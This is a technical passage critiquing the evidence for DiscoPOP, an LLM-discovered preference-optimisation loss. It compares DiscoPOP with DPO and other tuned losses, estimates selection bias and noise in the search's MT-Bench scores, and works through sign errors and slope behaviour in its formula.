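The study's most serious limitation for judging transfer is that Li didn't tune the variants. Li describes their settings as each method's published defaults, but ran SimPO with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, whereas its designers had searched β between 2.0 and 2.5. SimPO's target gap between the chosen and rejected answers' average log-probability per token is γ/β, which is 5 here. To reach it, the policy would have to make the chosen answer's tokens about 150 times as probable as the rejected answer's, on geometric average. SimPO's poor score may not show much about how it performs with sensible constants.

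### The same question with tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned and compared eight hand-designed losses in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, published at ICML in 2026. They tried at least six values of β for each loss, usually with three or four learning rates. The whole project took about 651 GPU-days, nearly 40 times as much compute as the DiscoPOP search.

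Gorbatovski and colleagues also had to make the training stages equal. ORPO and a similar loss, Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT), normally train a model in one stage. The researchers moved the imitation part into a separate stage of supervised fine-tuning and kept only the preference term for the next stage. They also multiplied the log-odds in both losses by a β, so that every loss had the same kind of parameter to tune.

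On Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 14.8% with one training stage to 24.1% with two, while DPO scored 23.4%. Comparing the methods as published would have put DPO almost 9 points ahead, but because of the order of training, not DPO's formula. In the main experiments, which used more fine-tuning data, tuning β instead of leaving it at 1 added 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT.

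The table shows each loss's best result after tuning. The summaries column shows the win rate against reference summaries, as judged by GPT-4o. The dialogue columns show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval after training on UltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs labeled by GPT-4. The math columns show average accuracy over six benchmarks, with no AI judge. The summary and dialogue results use Llama models, and the math results use Qwen 2.5 models.

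| Loss | Summaries, 3B | Dialogue, 3B | Dialogue, 8B | Math, 7B | Math, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
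| ASFT | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are *pairwise* losses, which depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. The other four are *pointwise* losses, which push the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down regardless of the gap between them.

No pairwise loss is consistently best. On dialogue, DPO scores highest of the four with the 3B model and lowest with the 8B model. The four 8B scores are within 1.4 points of each other, with standard errors of about 0.8. SimPO, which finished far behind in Li's variant table, scores about the same as the others on dialogue and about a point lower on math. These results agree with Tang and colleagues' earlier findings on summarization.

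DiscoPOP is also a pairwise loss, because it depends only on βρ. If it behaves like the hand-designed losses in its group, its advantage over a tuned DPO on an 8B model should be a point or two at most, and could just as well be negative. The comparison can't rule out an advantage of about 1 point, which is about the size of some of DiscoPOP's leads on AlpacaEval.

The best β found in tuning also varied widely between settings. DPO's was 0.003 for dialogue on the 8B Llama model, 0.01 for the same data on the 3B model, 0.05 for summaries and 0.1 for math on the 7B model. SimPO's ranged from 0.5 to 20.

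Taking the best of many runs can favor a loss that had more runs or a lucky one, so Gorbatovski and colleagues also averaged each loss's three best configurations. With the 8B model, the pairwise losses still scored higher, averaging 25.7% to 27.1%, compared with 20.3% to 22.8% for the pointwise losses. SimPO remained competitive even though it had only one learning rate at that size.

The paper's summary says that the way a loss compares the answers matters most, but it goes too far in calling the formula for an answer's score secondary. The researchers also tried a score based on the forward KL divergence, which measures drift from the reference model in the opposite direction from DPO's divergence. In a pairwise loss on the 14B model, with β tuned, this score reached 28.4% on math, 4.4 points below DPO. That gap is about three times the average gap between pairwise and pointwise losses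 on the same task. The scores that people use in practice perform alike, but a search that is free to choose the divergence, like the one by Alfano and colleagues, could do considerably worse than DPO.

### Rankings at different model sizes

Li's other experiment compared eight algorithms on Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. The algorithms were supervised fine-tuning, four preference losses and three forms of reinforcement learning (SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO), in which the model learns from newly generated answers. The reinforcement learning algorithms ran only on the two smallest models. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent. The default scoring rule accepts only answers in a fixed format, while the lenient rule in the last column also accepts numbers in other formats.

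| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | | | |
| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | | | |
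| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | | | |

Excluding reinforcement learning, SimPO ranked last at the three smaller sizes and first at 7B. DPO rose from fourth of five at 1.5B to second at 7B. Supervised fine-tuning ranked first at 1.5B and 3B but last at 7B, so picking the best performer at 1.5B would have meant training the 7B model with the worst of these methods.

Much of SimPO's rise comes from answer formatting. Under the lenient rule it drops to fourth at 7B, 4.0 points behind DPO. It trailed DPO by a similar margin on GSM8K (78.9% against 83.0%) when Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both losses on a Qwen 2.5 model of the same size. The 3B scores reflect mathematical ability even less. The starting model solves 62.9% of the problems under the lenient rule, and training lowered that to between 41% and 44% for the three methods with lenient scores.

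Some of the reversal remains under lenient scoring. Supervised fine-tuning still ranks first at 1.5B and last at 7B, and DPO rises from fourth to first. Li considered whether LoRA caused this, since only the 7B model in the main comparison was trained with it. That is unlikely, because LoRA and full training gave nearly the same results on the 3B model, although nobody ran full training at 7B. Untuned hyperparameters are a more plausible cause. All the preference losses used β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ at every size. If the best β changes with size, as it did for DPO on dialogue, the ranking at a fixed β can change even when the tuned losses would tie.

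In Li's hierarchy, the 50 points for model size mostly reflect the difference between the starting models, which score 19.6% at 0.5B and 75.8% at 7B before this training. The 10 points for the training paradigm partly reflect a change of data, because supervised fine-tuning used GSM8K's reference solutions, while the preference losses used the model's own answers.

Li also reports that the choice of algorithm stops mattering on other tasks. At 1.5B, the algorithms' scores span 19 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, and 0.47 on general reasoning benchmarks. But all of these models were trained only on GSM8K problems, and on the general benchmarks none moved more than 0.3 points from the starting model. As in DiscoPOP's summarization test, training had too little effect to reveal whether one loss was better. Finding out whether the losses tie on those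 tasks would require training on preference pairs from them. The study also doesn't test human preference.

Gorbatovski and colleagues found a clearer size effect in the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses. On dialogue, the average gap was 0.5 points with the 3B model and 5.1 with the 8B model. The two groups also separated clearly with Mistral 7B, as they did with the 8B Llama. On math, the gap grew from about 0.8 points at 7B to 1.5 at 14B. A search run on summaries with the 3B model would have picked APO-Zero from these eight losses, but APO-Zero is 5.1 points behind ORPO on dialogue with the 8B model.

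The proposed explanation is that a pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the policy's scores for the chosen and rejected answers, while a pointwise loss depends on each score separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scores are 5 and 3. Lowering both by 4 leaves a pairwise loss unchanged, but the preference term of ASFT, a pointwise method, is −log σ(chosen score) − log σ(−rejected score), which falls from 3.06 to 0.63 even though the ranking is no better. Pointwise losses therefore train the model to remove differences in average score between prompts, and Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that this uses up capacity the model could have used for pairs that are hard to rank. A small model can't do either on a hard task, and a large model can do both on an easy one, so the gap between the two kinds of loss should appear only between these extremes.

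They tested this explanation with tiny networks of one to eight hidden units on artificial pairs. When prompts had no built-in differences in score, all the losses did equally well. When they had such differences, the pairwise losses did clearly better at three units, but the gap closed above four. These results fit the explanation well, but it also implies that a large enough language model should close the gap on any given task, and on math the gap was still widening at 14 billion parameters. The results don't show how large the gap would be for a 70B model.

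### The data beside the loss

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, varied the preference data while holding the loss fixed, which neither of the other two studies did. They trained models with DPO on five open preference datasets, kept all training settings constant, and averaged the results over 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, math and code. With an 8B Llama model, the averages ranged from 50.2% to 54.0% across the datasets, compared with 50.1% before preference training. With a 7B Qwen 2.5 model, they ranged from 57.0% to 59.6%, compared with 56.6%.

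The choice of data mattered more on individual benchmarks. The Llama model scored 80.4% on following instructions with the best dataset and 69.9% with the worst. The worst dataset contains only code, and it gave the best results on programming.

The effects of dataset and loss can be compared most fairly on math, because Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained a Qwen 2.5 7B model, using one dataset and eight tuned losses. On GSM8K, accuracy varied by 5.5 points across datasets and 4.1 points across losses. On MATH, it varied by 6.8 points across datasets and 4.3 across losses, though the figure for losses comes from a 500-problem subset. Among DPO, IPO and ORPO alone, the GSM8K range shrinks to 0.7 points. So the dataset matters more than the loss, and far more among good losses, but the two effects are of the same order of magnitude when weak losses are included.

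Djuhera and colleagues didn't retune β for each dataset, so some of the apparent effect of the data may come from β suiting some datasets better than others. Still, by selecting pairs from all five datasets, they built a mixture that was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and did better on key benchmarks, using plain DPO throughout. For someone with a fixed budget, selecting data this way is a strong alternative to searching for a new loss.

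### Noisy labels and losses nobody has designed

Defenders of searching reply that an average tie can hide gains under particular conditions, most obviously when labels are noisy. On the simulated ant, the best evolved loss's lead over CPO was about three times as large with 30% of the labels flipped as with clean labels. Li's variants include two designed for unreliable labels, cDPO and RobustDPO, and both scored about a point above plain DPO. But Li's pairs came from math problems with checkable answers, so presumably too few labels were wrong for robustness to noise to matter much.

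Ordinary preference data are noisier. Djuhera and colleagues checked the labels in five datasets with a separate reward model, and in four of them it agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels. Some of the disagreements will come from the reward model's mistakes or from pairs of nearly identical answers, but the rest are bad labels. This partly supports the reply, since robustness to noise would be useful almost everywhere. But UltraFeedback is one of the four datasets, and the tuned pairwise losses tied on it anyway, which weakens the reply. For a loss to gain from resisting noise, it has to resist noise better than DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO do, or be used on data noisier than UltraFeedback.

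The amount of supervised fine-tuning data also changes the ranking. When Gorbatovski and colleagues used only 3% of the data, ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO, although it had been the worst of the eight losses with all the data. DPO and IPO, which use a reference model, did best when fine-tuning data were scarce. The researchers kept the constants they had tuned with the full data, so they were in effect testing how hand-designed losses transfer without retuning.

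The other reply is that a search can find losses unlike any in these comparisons. A tie among four pairwise losses doesn't prove that every function of βρ would tie with them, and no hand-designed loss has DiscoPOP's interval where the slope has the wrong sign. However, in the work on routes, the largest gains from searching came from a loss that also received the costs of the two solutions, and DiscoPOP has no equivalent input. The reply is therefore more convincing for searches that give the loss new information about each pair than for searches that only change the shape of the loss function.

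Adding DiscoPOP to the comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues would answer much of this question for models with 8 billion parameters. Each of their training runs took three to six hours on eight GPUs, so a grid of six values of β and four learning rates would need roughly 600 to 1,200 GPU-hours. Tuning DiscoPOP properly at that size would therefore take more compute than the search that found it.

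## Whether the search found a real advantage

The tests described so far can measure transfer only if DiscoPOP was better than DPO in the search setting. If it wasn't, its tie with DPO on Reddit summaries isn't a failed transfer, because there was no advantage to carry over. Lu's team published scores detailed enough to estimate how much of the search's ranking was luck.

### Small leads on 80 questions

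A model receives 160 grades on MT-Bench, two for each question, so one extra point on one answer raises its score by 0.006. DBAQL, the best candidate, led DPO by 0.090, or about 14 points in total. DiscoPOP led by 0.028, or between four and five points.

Two DPO models trained with the same recipe differed by 0.078 in score, almost three times DiscoPOP's lead. The one Lu and colleagues trained scored 7.888, and the public one, trained by others, scored 7.810. The scores of the seven catalogued losses span the same amount, from 7.900 to 7.978.

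A single pair of models is weak evidence, and differences in hardware or software may have contributed. But the run log contains two more losses that are nearly identical to DPO. GPT-4's first proposal subtracted a margin of 0.1 from ρ. With β = 0.05, this shifts βρ by 0.005 and changes the weight of any pair by at most half a percent. The resulting model scored 7.709, 0.178 below DPO. The second is the loss that favored pairs late in the batch. Each GPU processed only two pairs at a time, so their weights were in the ratio 0.9 to 1. This loss also roughly halved the gradient, but Adam largely cancels a common factor. It scored 7.872.

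These four scores have a standard deviation of 0.08. Training, the random sampling of answers and GPT-4's grading presumably all contribute to the variation. The scores of the two full DPO models differ by 0.078, which gives an estimated standard deviation of about 0.055 (0.078 divided by √2), so 0.05 is a cautious figure for the calculations below.

MT-Bench often fails to distinguish even models that differ much more. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang et al., 2024) compared 20 leading chatbots and found that the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap for 22.6% of pairs on MT-Bench and 83.2% on AlpacaEval with length control. Both benchmarks cost about $10 per model, so a search scored on AlpacaEval would have distinguished models better for the same money.

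### The best of a hundred

A search makes noise a bigger problem because it keeps the highest score. Suppose that 100 candidates are all exactly as good as DPO, and that each measured score is the true score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the highest measured score will be 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.125, above DPO's true score, even though no candidate is better than DPO. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse.

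| Equally good candidates | Expected lead of the best, in standard deviations | Lead if the deviation is 0.05 | Lead if it is 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.077 | 0.123 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.093 | 0.149 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.112 | 0.180 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.125 | 0.201 |

DBAQL's lead of 0.090 is smaller than the lead expected from luck alone in this example. But the example is too simple, because many of the real candidates were clearly worse than DPO and had little chance of winning. Of the first 14 losses that received a score in the published run, five scored above DPO or within 0.05 of it. If that share held for the whole search, about 35 candidates had a realistic chance of winning, and the expected lead from luck is about 0.105.

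DPO's score may also have been lucky, which would make the discovered losses look worse than they are. It was the highest of the four nearly identical runs, whose average is 7.820. Against that average, DiscoPOP leads by 0.096 and DBAQL by 0.158. But the larger standard deviation of 0.08 then applies, and the best of 35 equally good candidates would lead by about 0.17 by chance. Luck could therefore explain the winning score with either baseline, though that doesn't prove the true advantage was zero.

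Candidates usually differ somewhat in quality, so part of a winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how large a part. In its simplest form, with normally distributed quality and independent errors, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality and e is that of the measurement error. If both are 0.05, the best of 100 is expected to score 0.177 above the average candidate, and half of that is real. The search has then found a better loss and doubled its apparent benefit. If s is much smaller than e, nearly all of the lead is luck.

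Hu and Tang studied language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. They then measured accuracy on 600 other questions. The final selection score overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points when the models used 16 questions for selection, and by 1 to 5 points when they used 256. In one setting with 16 questions, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on the other questions fell by 0.6 points. These loops changed only the instructions, whereas a search for losses trains a new model for every candidate, which adds another source of luck.

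The obvious remedy is to test the leading candidates again. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, studied searches for programs that coordinate several language model calls to solve competition math problems. When they re-evaluated the winning programs ten times instead of three, the accuracies fell, and two search methods that had seemed to differ performed about equally. They recommend scoring every candidate with little compute, then re-evaluating roughly the top fifth more thoroughly. In one of their searches, this produced a better program that remained better on new problems.

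The DiscoPOP paper does not report training the search's top 20 candidates four more times each, which would have added about 320 GPU-hours to the original 400. It also does not report a simpler check, training DPO itself ten times to see how high the best run scored, which would have taken 40 GPU-hours.

### Search scores against held-out scores

If the search scores reflected real differences between losses, the losses with the best scores should also tend to do best elsewhere. The table ranks the seven catalogued losses by MT-Bench score and by length-controlled win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval. The last two columns show the difference between the two ranks (d) and its square.

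| Loss | MT-Bench | Rank | Win rate (%) | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 1 | 54.40 | 7 | −6 | 36 |
| AQL | 7.953 | 2 | 60.94 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 3 | 64.14 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 4 | 64.41 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| CELL | 7.925 | 5 | 57.48 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 6 | 65.18 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| PFL | 7.900 | 7 | 56.14 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The squares add up to 70. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is

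1 − 6 · Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 70) / (7 × 48) = −0.25

The loss that ranked first in the search came last, and the one ranked sixth came first, but seven losses are too few to prove much. Two unrelated rankings of seven items give a correlation at least this far from zero more than half the time. The seven were also selected from about 100 candidates and had almost equal search scores. MT-Bench may well have separated good losses from terrible ones, such as the failed attempt at label smoothing that scored 6.425, but a table of only the selected losses can't show that.

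The result also depends on the measure. The correlation is +0.14 with the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4, and it ranges from −0.25 to +0.43 over all eight AlpacaEval and summarization measures, so the table shows the least favorable case. With seven losses, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of these do. The search's ranking of the best candidates therefore carried little or no detectable information, but the data don't show that it ranked losses backwards.

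AlpacaEval reused the models that were already trained, so a model that was unusually good because of a lucky training run should have done well there too. DBAQL fell instead, which suggests that its score on the 80 questions came from a good fit to them or from generous grades. A loss that won through a lucky training run should also do well on AlpacaEval, so only training again can expose it.

### Choosing DiscoPOP after the tests

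If Lu and colleagues had chosen a loss by search score alone, they would have chosen DBAQL, whose held-out results were disappointing. Instead, they singled out DiscoPOP after testing all seven losses on other tasks, citing its "unconventional properties and performance". This was a sensible way to choose a loss to release, since the held-out tests were probably more informative than MT-Bench. But because the held-out results helped to select DiscoPOP, they are no longer a clean test of it.

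If seven losses are equally good, the one that scores best on any one measure is expected to be 1.35 standard deviations above their average by chance. This bias is probably smaller for DiscoPOP on most measures, because the researchers considered several tests and the loss's odd shape when choosing it. The bias is most worrying for the length-controlled win rate against the starting model, where DiscoPOP came first and had its most impressive lead over DPO.

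That lead looks much stronger than the one the paper's introduction cites.

| AlpacaEval measure | DiscoPOP | DPO | Lead | Standard error of the lead | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 | 13.21 ± 1.02 | 11.23 ± 0.97 | 1.98 | 1.41 | 1.4 |
| Length-controlled, against starting model | 65.18 ± 0.32 | 63.34 ± 0.30 | 1.84 | 0.44 | 4.2 |

The standard error of each lead is the square root of the sum of the two models' squared standard errors. This treats the errors as independent, although both models answered the same prompts. A lead of 1.4 standard errors could easily arise by chance, but one of 4.2 almost never would if the standard errors accounted for every source of random variation.

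They cover only the choice of prompts. A ratio of 4.2 is good evidence that this DiscoPOP model would also beat this DPO model on other prompts of the same kind, but it doesn't show that another model trained with DiscoPOP would beat another one trained with DPO. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) draws the same distinction for 7-billion-parameter models and advises crediting a gain to a change in training only if the gain exceeds seed noise.

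On the same measure, the DPO model from Lu's team scored 63.34% and the public DPO model scored 59.88%. The difference of 3.46 points, or 6.8 standard errors, is significant by this test even though both models were trained with the same loss. Against GPT-4 with length control, the order reverses and the public model leads by 1.92 points. Unless something other than chance separated the two training runs, retraining alone could easily produce a lead as large as DiscoPOP's 1.84 points.

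More training runs could show whether DiscoPOP has a real advantage over DPO on MT-Bench, but it would take a lot of compute to confirm a difference that a user would probably never notice. With a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, each loss would need about 25 runs before a true difference of 0.028 reached two standard errors. That is about 200 GPU-hours for both losses together. With a standard deviation of 0.08, each loss would need about 65 runs, for a total of 520 GPU-hours, which is more than the search itself used.

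### What GPT-4 learned from the scores

Noise in the scores affects the proposals too, because GPT-4 used each score to decide what to try next. GPT-4 also misread scores that were still in the prompt. After the small-margin loss scored 7.709, it wrote that this loss had "outperformed the hinge and ipo losses", which had scored higher, at 7.881 and 7.840. It then proposed a larger, variable margin, which scored 7.519. It made a similar misreading with the mixture that scored 7.738.

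Even when GPT-4 read the scores correctly, it could mistake noise for improvement. Later in the run, it tried DPO with ρ divided by 2, which is the same as halving β. The score was 7.869, up from 7.841 for the previous proposal, and GPT-4 concluded that the change had a positive effect. The difference is 0.028, the same as DiscoPOP's lead over DPO, and just as likely to be noise. GPT-4 then attributed the supposed improvement to better-calibrated probabilities and based its next idea on that explanation. A current model would make fewer reading errors, but it would learn no more from a score that varies by 0.05 or more between identical runs.

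This kind of search may be especially vulnerable to noise. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same evolutionary search with 15 language models on eight tasks and analyzed about 72,000 proposed solutions. The models that did best made frequent small improvements to solutions that were already good. How often a run improved on its best result so far explained about 20% of the variation in final performance, twice as much as the model's ability to solve the task without a search. Proposing more unusual solutions didn't help on average.

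In six of the eight tasks, a program could compute the score exactly, such as the length of a tour or the number of bins used, so a search could safely keep an improvement of 0.1%. The other two tasks involved improving prompts for another language model, whose outputs can vary. When Zhang and colleagues replaced some proposals with those of a model that was worse at refining solutions, results got much worse on tours and bin packing, but less consistently so on the one prompt task they tested. Noise is one possible reason, though they didn't test that. This is a problem for preference losses because language models seem to be best at making small refinements, which are the hardest improvements to detect with MT-Bench.

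They also found that most improvements come early in a search. Noise alone produces the same pattern, a curve of best scores that rises and then flattens. Among 100 equally good candidates, a new best score should appear about four times after the first candidate, with about two of these in the first ten. The examples of improvement over time in the DiscoPOP paper therefore don't show by themselves that the search was making progress. The image study is better evidence that GPT-4 can use feedback, because withholding the scores made later proposals worse.

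### Losses that did well more than once

Defenders of the search can reply that luck is unlikely to explain repeated good results. DiscoPOP, PADLL and AQFL beat DPO in every AlpacaEval comparison, and PADLL also did well on summarization.

The AlpacaEval part of this reply is weak. The four measures come from the same trained models and mostly the same answers, so they are closer to one test than to four. Also, if DPO and the seven discovered losses were all equally good, DPO would be equally likely to finish in any of the eight places, so at least three losses would beat it 62.5% of the time. It came fourth on three measures and fifth on the other, which is about the middle.

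Agreement between AlpacaEval and summarization is more persuasive because the summarization test used newly trained models. PADLL has the highest plain win rate against the starting model of the seven losses on both tests, PFL has the lowest on both, and DiscoPOP ranks third on one and second on the other. The rank correlation between the two tests is 0.61, while their correlations with the search score are 0.32 and 0.25. Seven losses are too few to be sure, but this pattern is what one would expect if the losses really differ and MT-Bench was too coarse to rank them.

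Real differences among the discovered losses don't imply that any of them is better than DPO. PADLL is the strongest candidate, but it led DPO by only 0.27 and 0.96 points in the plain win rates for summaries, both well below one standard error. DPO beat most of the discovered losses on every summarization measure.

The film-review results are the hardest to attribute to luck. DiscoPOP earned more reward than DPO at three neighboring values of β, each with its own training runs. If the two losses were equally good and the comparisons independent, DiscoPOP would win all three about one time in eight, so this result is only suggestive. It does raise the possibility that DiscoPOP is a good loss even if the search picked it because of noise. Its advantage may then first become visible in a setting other than the one where it was found.

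## Settings of the search that remain in the formula

Even if DiscoPOP is better than DPO in the search setting, its formula may only work with the constants used there. Lu's team trained every candidate with β = 0.05, and the code GPT-4 wrote for DiscoPOP depends on this value in a place where β doesn't appear. Anyone who changes β therefore has to choose between two versions of the loss.

### Two versions of DiscoPOP

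Both versions mix the logistic and exponential losses in the same way:

f = (1 − w) · log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + w · exp(−βρ)

The weight is w = σ(ρ) in GPT-4's code and w = σ(βρ/τ), with τ = 0.05, in the formula that Lu and colleagues published. The two versions are identical only when β = 0.05, where βρ/τ equals ρ.

The scores gave GPT-4 little feedback that would help it avoid the problem, because a loss that failed at β = 0.1 would have received the same score as one that didn't.

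After the search, the researchers noticed that β in GPT-4's code also changes the shape of the loss. They want β to control only how strongly the policy is held to the reference model, and they warn that changing the shape could stop a model from converging or make it collapse. They added τ to prevent this. The dialogue and summarization runs all used β = 0.05, so their scores apply to both GPT-4's code and the published form. The film-review runs varied β and used the published form.

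Both versions can still be found. Sakana AI's *DiscoPOP-zephyr-7b-gemma*, the download page for the trained model, defines DiscoPOP by GPT-4's code and doesn't mention τ. The paper prints the formula four times, twice with a sign error. One error makes the logistic part negative, so the loss falls without limit as the policy ranks a pair more wrongly. The other makes the exponential part grow as the ranking improves. Anyone reimplementing the loss should check it against the code at β = 0.05.

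### The slope at the start of training

At the first step of training, ρ = 0 for every pair, so the slope there determines the direction of the first update. Write w = σ(kρ), where k is 1 in GPT-4's code and β/τ = 20β in the published form. Three things change as ρ rises from 0:

- The weight shifts from the logistic part, which is 0.693, to the exponential part, which is 1. The slope of σ(kρ) at 0 is k/4, so this raises the loss at a rate of (k/4)(1 − 0.693) = 0.0767k.
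- The logistic part falls at a rate of β/2. It has half the weight, so it contributes −0.25β.
- The exponential part falls at a rate of β, also with half the weight, and contributes −0.5β.

The total slope is 0.0767k − 0.75β. For GPT-4's code this is 0.077 − 0.75β, and for the published form it is 1.534β − 0.75β = 0.784β.

| β | GPT-4's code | Published form | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.069 | +0.008 | −0.005 |
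| 0.05 | +0.039 | +0.039 | −0.025 |
| 0.1 | +0.002 | +0.078 | −0.050 |
| 0.5 | −0.298 | +0.392 | −0.250 |
| 1 | −0.673 | +0.784 | −0.500 |

The published form has a positive slope at every β, but the slope of GPT-4's code turns negative once β exceeds about 0.10. At β = 0.5, training with the code starts in the same direction as DPO and slightly faster, while training with the published form starts in the opposite direction.

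A positive slope means the update lowers ρ, which makes the rejected answer more likely relative to the chosen one. (The paper calls the gradient at this point negative, but its formula makes it positive.) At the first step, all the pairs have the same slope, so DiscoPOP's gradient at β = 0.05 is DPO's gradient on the same batch multiplied by about −1.6. Adam largely cancels the 1.6 but not the minus sign, so the first update is about the same size as DPO's but in nearly the opposite direction.

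Training can still succeed because the wrong-way push is limited. At β = 0.05, the loss pushes ρ down only between its local minimum at ρ = −2.37 and its local maximum at ρ = 1.44, and the slope there never exceeds about 0.041. Outside that range it pushes ρ up, with a slope of −0.025 at ρ = −5 and −0.037 at ρ = 5. Pairs at the minimum have a slope of zero and hardly affect the update. Even while the average ρ is falling, an update will raise ρ for some pairs, because different answers depend on the model's weights in different ways. Any pair that passes the local maximum is then pushed further up.

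Once a fair number of pairs have moved above the maximum, little prevents the rest from doing the same. This is an inference from the slopes, but it fits the film-review data, where most pairs ended up above the maximum. The wrong-way phase must also have been short in the search, because a whole run had only about 110 updates, with 128 pairs per update and two passes through about 7,000 pairs.

### The interval at other values of β

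The paper gives the positions of the minimum and maximum as −2.3714 and 1.44012 and labels them as values of βρ. That label can't be right, because the loss at βρ = −2.3714 is 2.46, not the 0.786 that the paper reports. The numbers fit if they are values of ρ at β = 0.05, or equivalently of βρ/τ. If they were values of βρ, the interval between them would run from ρ = −47 to ρ = 29 at the β used in the search.

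The published form depends on β and ρ only through their product, so its minimum is always at βρ = −0.119 and its maximum at βρ = 0.072. Lowering β widens the interval in ρ between them and raising β narrows it, but the height of the bump stays the same. In GPT-4's code, the interval also widens at low β, but more slowly, and it disappears above β ≈ 0.11.

| β | Interval in ρ, published form | Interval in ρ, GPT-4's code | Film reviews (published form) |
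|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −11.9 to 7.2 | −4.1 to 3.4 | Stuck |
| 0.025 | −4.7 to 2.9 | −3.2 to 2.3 | Converged |
| 0.05 | −2.4 to 1.4 | −2.4 to 1.4 | Converged |
| 0.1 | −1.2 to 0.7 | −1.2 to 0.1 | Converged |
| 0.5 | −0.24 to 0.14 | None | Converged |
| 1 | −0.12 to 0.07 | None | Converged |
| 2.5 | −0.05 to 0.03 | None | Collapsed |
| 5 | −0.02 to 0.01 | None | Collapsed |

At β = 0.01, the model that was supposed to write positive reviews wrote mostly negative ones and earned a reward of about 0.15. Lu and colleagues suspect that it was stuck in the local minimum, and the calculation supports this. The minimum is at ρ = −11.9, so a policy that settles there has moved a long way toward the rejected answers. A pair would have to gain 19 units of ρ to get over the bump, compared with less than 4 at β = 0.05.

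The correction may have contributed to this failure. With GPT-4's original code, the interval at β = 0.01 is 7.5 units wide, almost the same as with the published form at β = 0.025, where training went well. Training with the original code might therefore have worked at β = 0.01, but the film-review runs didn't use that code, so they didn't test this.

An interval less than a tenth of a unit wide can hardly trap anything, so the collapses at β = 2.5 and 5 need another explanation. The loss spiked, and then the model began to output NaN (not-a-number) values. The researchers attribute this to a large gradient inside the interval and suggest gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update. At β = 5, the slope at ρ = 0 is indeed 3.9, a hundred times the slope at β = 0.05.

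Arithmetic overflow could also be responsible. A program that follows the formula as written calculates exp(−βρ) for every pair, even where its weight is practically zero. An ordinary 32-bit number can't hold exp(x) when x is above about 88.7. A single pair with ρ = −18 exceeds this limit at β = 5, as does one with ρ = −36 at β = 2.5. The program then multiplies infinity by zero, and the result isn't a number. At β = 0.05, ρ would have to fall below about −1,770, so the problem would never have occurred during the search. If this was the cause, limiting the exponent would help, but clipping wouldn't, because a gradient that isn't a number stays that way after clipping.

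GPT-4's code has no interval at these high values of β, but it would be dangerous because its weight σ(ρ) doesn't shrink fast enough to offset the exponential. At β = 2.5 and ρ = −10, the weighted exponential part is over 3 million, while DPO's whole loss is 25. In the published form, the same part is practically zero. The researchers were right that the original code could make training collapse. Their correction removes that danger but widens the interval at low β.

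In the film-review sweep, DiscoPOP training failed at three of the nine values of β. The paper suggests that this happened because the search used only β = 0.05. Sakana AI was less candid in its announcement, which said that DiscoPOP has "many nice properties" across tasks and hyperparameters.

### Longer and shorter answers

A change of data could have a similar effect even if β stays at 0.05. The reasoning below is inferred from the formula, not measured.

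Because ρ sums over tokens, it grows with length. Suppose both answers in a pair have the same number of tokens, and the policy has raised the log-probability per token by an average of 0.01 more for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. Then ρ is 0.5 if the answers have 50 tokens, which is inside the interval, and 5 if they have 500, which is outside it. DiscoPOP's updates go in opposite directions in these two cases, even though the policy has learned the same amount per token.

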